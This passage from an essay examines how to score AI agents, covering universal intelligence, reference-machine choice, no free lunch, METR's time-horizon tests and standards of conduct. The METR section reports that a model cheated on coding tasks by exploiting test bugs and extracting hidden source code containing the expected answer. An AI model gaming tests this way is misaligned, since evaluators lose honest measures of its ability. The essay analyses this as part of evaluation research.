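We can learn about values from these experiments only if the agents adopt the values in their instructions. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, created about 1,200 characters from respondents to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as the retirement age and limits on farmers' water use. In about 4,000 conversations with three language models, more than half of the characters failed to express their assigned values from the start, and only 2% to 7% drifted from them later. Removing details such as a character's age and job helped with some models, but the overall mix of values still didn't match the survey.

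CIVA's agents may have done better, because one strongly worded value is easier to adopt than a whole character, and Zhang and colleagues checked them with standard questionnaires. But questionnaires only record what an agent says it values, and experiments with fitted utility functions have found that models' stated choices can be a poor guide to their behaviour. A better check would test whether each agent acts on its assigned value when doing so means giving something up, both before it meets the others and after they have interacted for a while.

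The numbers from these simulations shouldn't be applied to real deployments. CIVA's main results come from 25 copies of a 2024 model in one very poor economy, and newer models may respond differently to the same instructions. Newer models aren't necessarily more varied, either. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, agents on GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, while agents on the older GPT-5 mini scored 31.4. An objective trained into a model may also be more stable than one given in a prompt. CIVA is good evidence that a minority of agents can cause a community to collapse, but we can't use it to estimate how large a minority would be dangerous among the systems that a company or government plans to use.

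### When sameness helps

Similarity can also be useful. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had people and 16 language models play a game in which they named things such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version, two players succeeded if they gave the same answer, and in another if their answers differed.

| How often two players gave the same answer | People | Copies of one model |
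|---|---|---|
| When the aim was to match | 31% | 72% |
| When the aim was to differ | 3.5% | 27% |

Copies of a model were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. The models' written reasoning often showed that they understood the second game and were looking for an obscure answer, but two copies that reason alike can easily arrive at the same one.

Giving different answers should be easy, since two players who each pick a letter at random will match in only one game in 26 on average, or 3.8% of the time. Models matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Pairing different models also reduced matches, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. But these last two changes also reduced matches in the first game, where the players wanted to match.

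An assessor therefore has to know what the agents will be doing. Delivery robots from several companies should all keep to the same side of a corridor, but they shouldn't all wait for the same lift. In both games the two players shared an aim, so they needed a way to choose differently, such as a random number or an agreement about who goes where. Giving them different objectives would not have fixed their failure to differ.

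## Scoring agents against one standard

We can try to score agents on one scale even if they have no objective in common, but we should keep competence separate from conduct. Competence is how well an agent can achieve a goal it is given, while conduct is how it behaves and whom that helps or harms. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally good at opening doors, and a score that combined their skill with their behaviour would be of little use to a customer or a judge.

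### Universal intelligence

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of competence for every possible agent. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, recount that it began with a survey of some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter condensed into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, such as a game of chess. The measure includes every environment that a computer program could produce, and it gives an agent π the score

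Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, and this total has an upper limit. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first.

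AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, called the measure "formal, objective and non-anthropocentric".

The environments supply the rewards, so nobody has to compare the agents' own utilities. But this means the measure doesn't account for what an agent wants. It can't distinguish a kind agent from a cruel one, and it would underrate a capable agent that didn't care about the rewards.

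No program can compute K for every environment, so a practical test has to approximate the measure. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a very simple language, used them as environments, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Short programs come up more often when the bits are random, so simple environments automatically get more weight.

### The choice of machine

The shortest program for an environment depends on the language we write it in, or formally, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Veness point out that there is no standard choice. For example, a language designed for handling lists gives more weight to environments that lists describe compactly than a language designed for logic does.

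Suppose there are only two environments and two agents, P and Q. On one machine, the shortest programs for the environments are 1 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| | Reward in the first environment | Reward in the second | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
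| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

P wins on the first machine and Q wins on the second, though neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine alters the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that the choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run, because a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. This result doesn't carry over to agents, because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess, while an agent never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently.

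Leike and Hutter use this difference to make AIXI fail. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they design a machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI gets close to the lowest possible score on the original measure.

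We can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the measure's machine so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. We choose a machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment that gives no reward for ever if the agent first turns left, and the maximum reward for ever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter prove that any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum if we choose the right machine. If agents have a limited lifetime, some machine gives all policies the same score.

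Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that the new machine can run the original machine's programs after only a short translation. This can still allow rigged machines. If the tiny reward in the AIXI example is 0.001, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the original. The requirement also assumes that we have already chosen an original machine.

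Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to matter less in practice, and thought a useful test was still possible with ordinary learning programs and a fairly natural machine. That seems reasonable, and the theorems don't contradict it. But the score still depends on which machine somebody chose, so it isn't the objective measure Hutter described.

### No free lunch

An assessor can't avoid choosing weights by counting every problem equally. In 1997 the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready showed why with their "no free lunch" theorem, which covers methods that search a finite list of options for a good one and never check the same option twice. All such methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the options.

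For example, suppose each of three boxes in a row has a 50% chance of containing a coin, and an agent may open two of them. Two agents start with the left box. If it is empty, one agent opens the middle box and the other opens the right box. The table shows how often each agent finds a coin.

| How often neighbouring boxes match | Agent that tries the middle box | Agent that tries the right-hand box |
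|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 55% | 59% |
| 10% of the time | 95% | 59% |

In the first row, all eight arrangements of coins are equally likely, and the agents tie, as the theorem requires.

The usual reply is that real problems have patterns, such as nearby towns having similar weather, so agents that learn from experience have an advantage. If problems were drawn uniformly from all possible ones, almost all would be patternless, since fewer than one in a thousand random bit strings can be compressed by more than ten bits.

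The reply is correct, and a measure can reflect it, for example by weighting environments by simplicity. But the reply doesn't determine which weights to use. The two lower rows of the table both have a pattern, but they favour different agents. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine could resemble the real world and so weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it, though they note that such a machine would be much harder to build. The likelihoods would also depend on where the agent worked, since a fishing boat and a tax office present different challenges.

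### What counts as success

Practical tests use a list of tasks instead of every computable environment, and assessors have to decide what counts as completing each one. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

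Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
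| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. According to Transformer, the usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

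A simpler example shows how the scoring rule can change a ranking. Suppose three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each attempt 100 tasks.

| | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed | Score if cheating is failure | Score if discarded | Score if cheating is success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Birch | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cedar | 65 | 20 | 15 | 65% | 81% | 85% |

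Birch beats Ash only when cheating counts as failure. Discarding the cheating attempts inflates the score of a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. It also removed all of METR's data on several of its most informative long tasks.

How to score cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a job should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what the model could do to a computer network should treat the exploits it used to cheat as evidence of skill. Reporting honest successes and cheating separately is better, because a single score mixes competence with conduct.

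The choice of tasks also determines how much each kind of work counts toward the score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about the future of work. He quotes METR's own account, which says that all the tasks can be scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies.

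METR has since broadened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and models do worse at those that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed for AI systems useful. So whether a model is more competent than a person can depend on how much coding counts relative to judgement. Two models might still rank in the same order on both kinds of task, but an assessor has to check.

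### Four standards of conduct

To score conduct, an assessor has to say whose standard applies. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

| Standard | What it can compare | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own objective | Different choices by the same agent | Which of two agents with different objectives does better |
| The principal's objective | Agents doing the same job for the same principal | Whether the principal's aims are good |
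| A floor of common rules | Any agents to which the rules apply | Which of the agents that pass is best |
| A pluralist target | Agents serving the same population | Whether that population's views are right |

An agent can score well on its own objective just because that objective is easy to achieve. The slow clock, for example, perfectly satisfies the utility function we invented for it. Comparing how far two agents fall short of different objectives also requires a common scale, as adding people's utilities does.

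The principal's objective is a more useful standard for an employer, but an agent may affect several people whose interests conflict. Suppose a company tells its support agent to sell upgrades, and a confused elderly caller has already said she can't afford one. An agent that makes the sale may score well if the company is the principal and badly if the customer is. An agent that loyally serves a criminal can also score well by this standard.

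In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a minimum standard that every AI system should meet, whatever its users prefer. They make competence the objective and treat accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints on how a system may pursue it. No amount of success can make up for breaking a constraint. For example, a system may write a persuasive sales pitch, but it may not invent a customer's testimonial. When it can't help without breaking a constraint, it should refuse.

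Kazeev and Phan reject people's average preferences as the standard because people often reward flattery over correction and some common preferences help keep bad institutions in place. In one survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable. A system that matched local opinion might therefore help users with bribery.

One objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than opinion. We can check accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, and honesty against what the system itself treats as probable. Lawfulness depends on whether people apply rules predictably and impartially.

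The reply works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, because predictable rules can also be unjust. Kazeev and Phan also admit that strict honesty would drive users away, so they settle for a standard higher than the surrounding society's. An assessor then has to decide how much higher, and may have to set different pass marks in different societies.

A floor also gives no way to rank the agents that pass it, and an agent that refuses every request may pass easily. Kazeev and Phan use competence to separate such agents, but they say the user's goal determines which outcomes count. So above the floor, the standard is again close to the principal's objective.

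Pluralist targets are meant to represent people's disagreements. Kazeev and Phan summarise three kinds that Sorensen and colleagues described in 2024. A system meets an Overton target by presenting the range of reasonable views, a steerable target by adopting a particular view on request, and a distributional target by giving answers that vary as a population's do.

Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes to a question, 30% would answer no, and 10% would answer "not sure". A system that always answers yes would have to change 40% of its answers to match this distribution. One that answers yes 50% of the time, no 40% of the time and "not sure" 10% of the time would have to change only 10%, so it is closer to the distributional target. But even a system that matched the distribution perfectly would fail the Overton target if each reply gave only one view, and neither result shows whether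 the system can adopt a view on request. An assessor who reports only that a system is "pluralistic" therefore leaves out which target it met.

Somebody also has to choose the population and decide which views are reasonable. Kazeev and Phan would allow pluralism in language and customs, and in real trade-offs such as growth against conservation, but not where it would violate the minimum standard. This seems sensible, though people will disagree about where to draw the boundary.

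### Testing for coherence first

It is hard to tell whether an agent meets any of these standards if its choices depend on how a question is phrased. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) therefore proposes four tests that an agent should pass before anyone judges the content of its values.

- Stability: rewording a situation without changing anything morally relevant shouldn't change the agent's choice.
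- Monotonicity: raising the stakes step by step may change the choice, but shouldn't make it go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the agent shouldn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability: if everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the agent should choose that option.

The highest score on each of the four tests is 1. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so an agent that gets zero on any test gets zero overall.

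Libert and colleagues tested nine language models on three scripted dilemmas: whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval, whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to explain a financial company's data policy or only link to it. Each model faced each dilemma 3,500 times, with five wordings and five levels of stakes. Rewording alone changed how often one model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one case. Success in one dilemma didn't carry over to the others. For example, Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the chemical leak but 0.36 on the data policy.

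Agents with opposite values can do equally well on these tests. In the data policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always explained the policy and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 usually gave only the link and scored 0.80. People who disagree about ethics can therefore use the same tests, but a high score is no evidence of good conduct. An agent would get a perfect score if it always sold the upgrade to the confused customer, except when everyone involved agreed that it shouldn't.

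Libert and colleagues suggest alignment can't meaningfully apply to agents this unstable. I think that goes too far, because the unstable choices were between two options the researchers themselves consider defensible. If an agent's values leave two options unranked, picking one arbitrarily needn't betray those values, yet the decisiveness test penalises it. The effect of wording is more worrying, because someone who knows which phrases change the agent's choices could steer it. We also can't estimate from three scripted dilemmas how often this would happen in real use.

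### Rankings that survive every weighting

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. One agent scores at least as well as another under every set of weights if and only if it does at least as well in every environment. If it does worse in one, we can make it score lower overall by putting nearly all the weight there. Suppose an agent R earns 0.95 in the first of our two environments and 0.4 in the second. R beats P, which earns 0.9 and 0.2, whatever the weights. R beats Q, which earns 0.3 and 0.8, only if the first environment has enough weight.

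The same approach works for scoring rules. Cedar outscores both Ash and Birch under all three rules. It also cheats less often than Ash, so it is better than Ash in both competence and conduct. But Birch never cheats, so someone who cares about cheating for its own sake can't rank Cedar and Birch without deciding how many honest successes make up for one act of cheating.

Comparisons of this kind are also harder to manipulate by padding the test. Adding fifty near-copies of a task can change which agent has the higher average, but it won't change whether one agent is better at every task if each agent does as well on the copies as on the original.

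One agent can be at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere only if the list of environments is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens when the list includes every computable environment. If a first agent seems to beat a second in this way, we can find a point where the two act differently and construct an environment that gives the second agent the maximum reward from then on and the first nothing. Every policy is then Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. An assessor therefore has to justify the list, since leaving out the tasks an agent is good at can make it look worse at everything.

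Libert and colleagues report scores that include both kinds of comparison, but present them as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of models.

| | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Qwen beats DeepSeek in all three dilemmas, so no weighting of the dilemmas can reverse their order, though a different way of combining the four tests within each dilemma might. Kimi has a higher average than Qwen only because of the data policy dilemma. If the other two dilemmas count equally, Kimi leads Qwen only when the data policy dilemma has more than about 30% of the weight. If an assessor publishes that threshold along with the separate scores, readers who prefer other weights can work out their own ranking.
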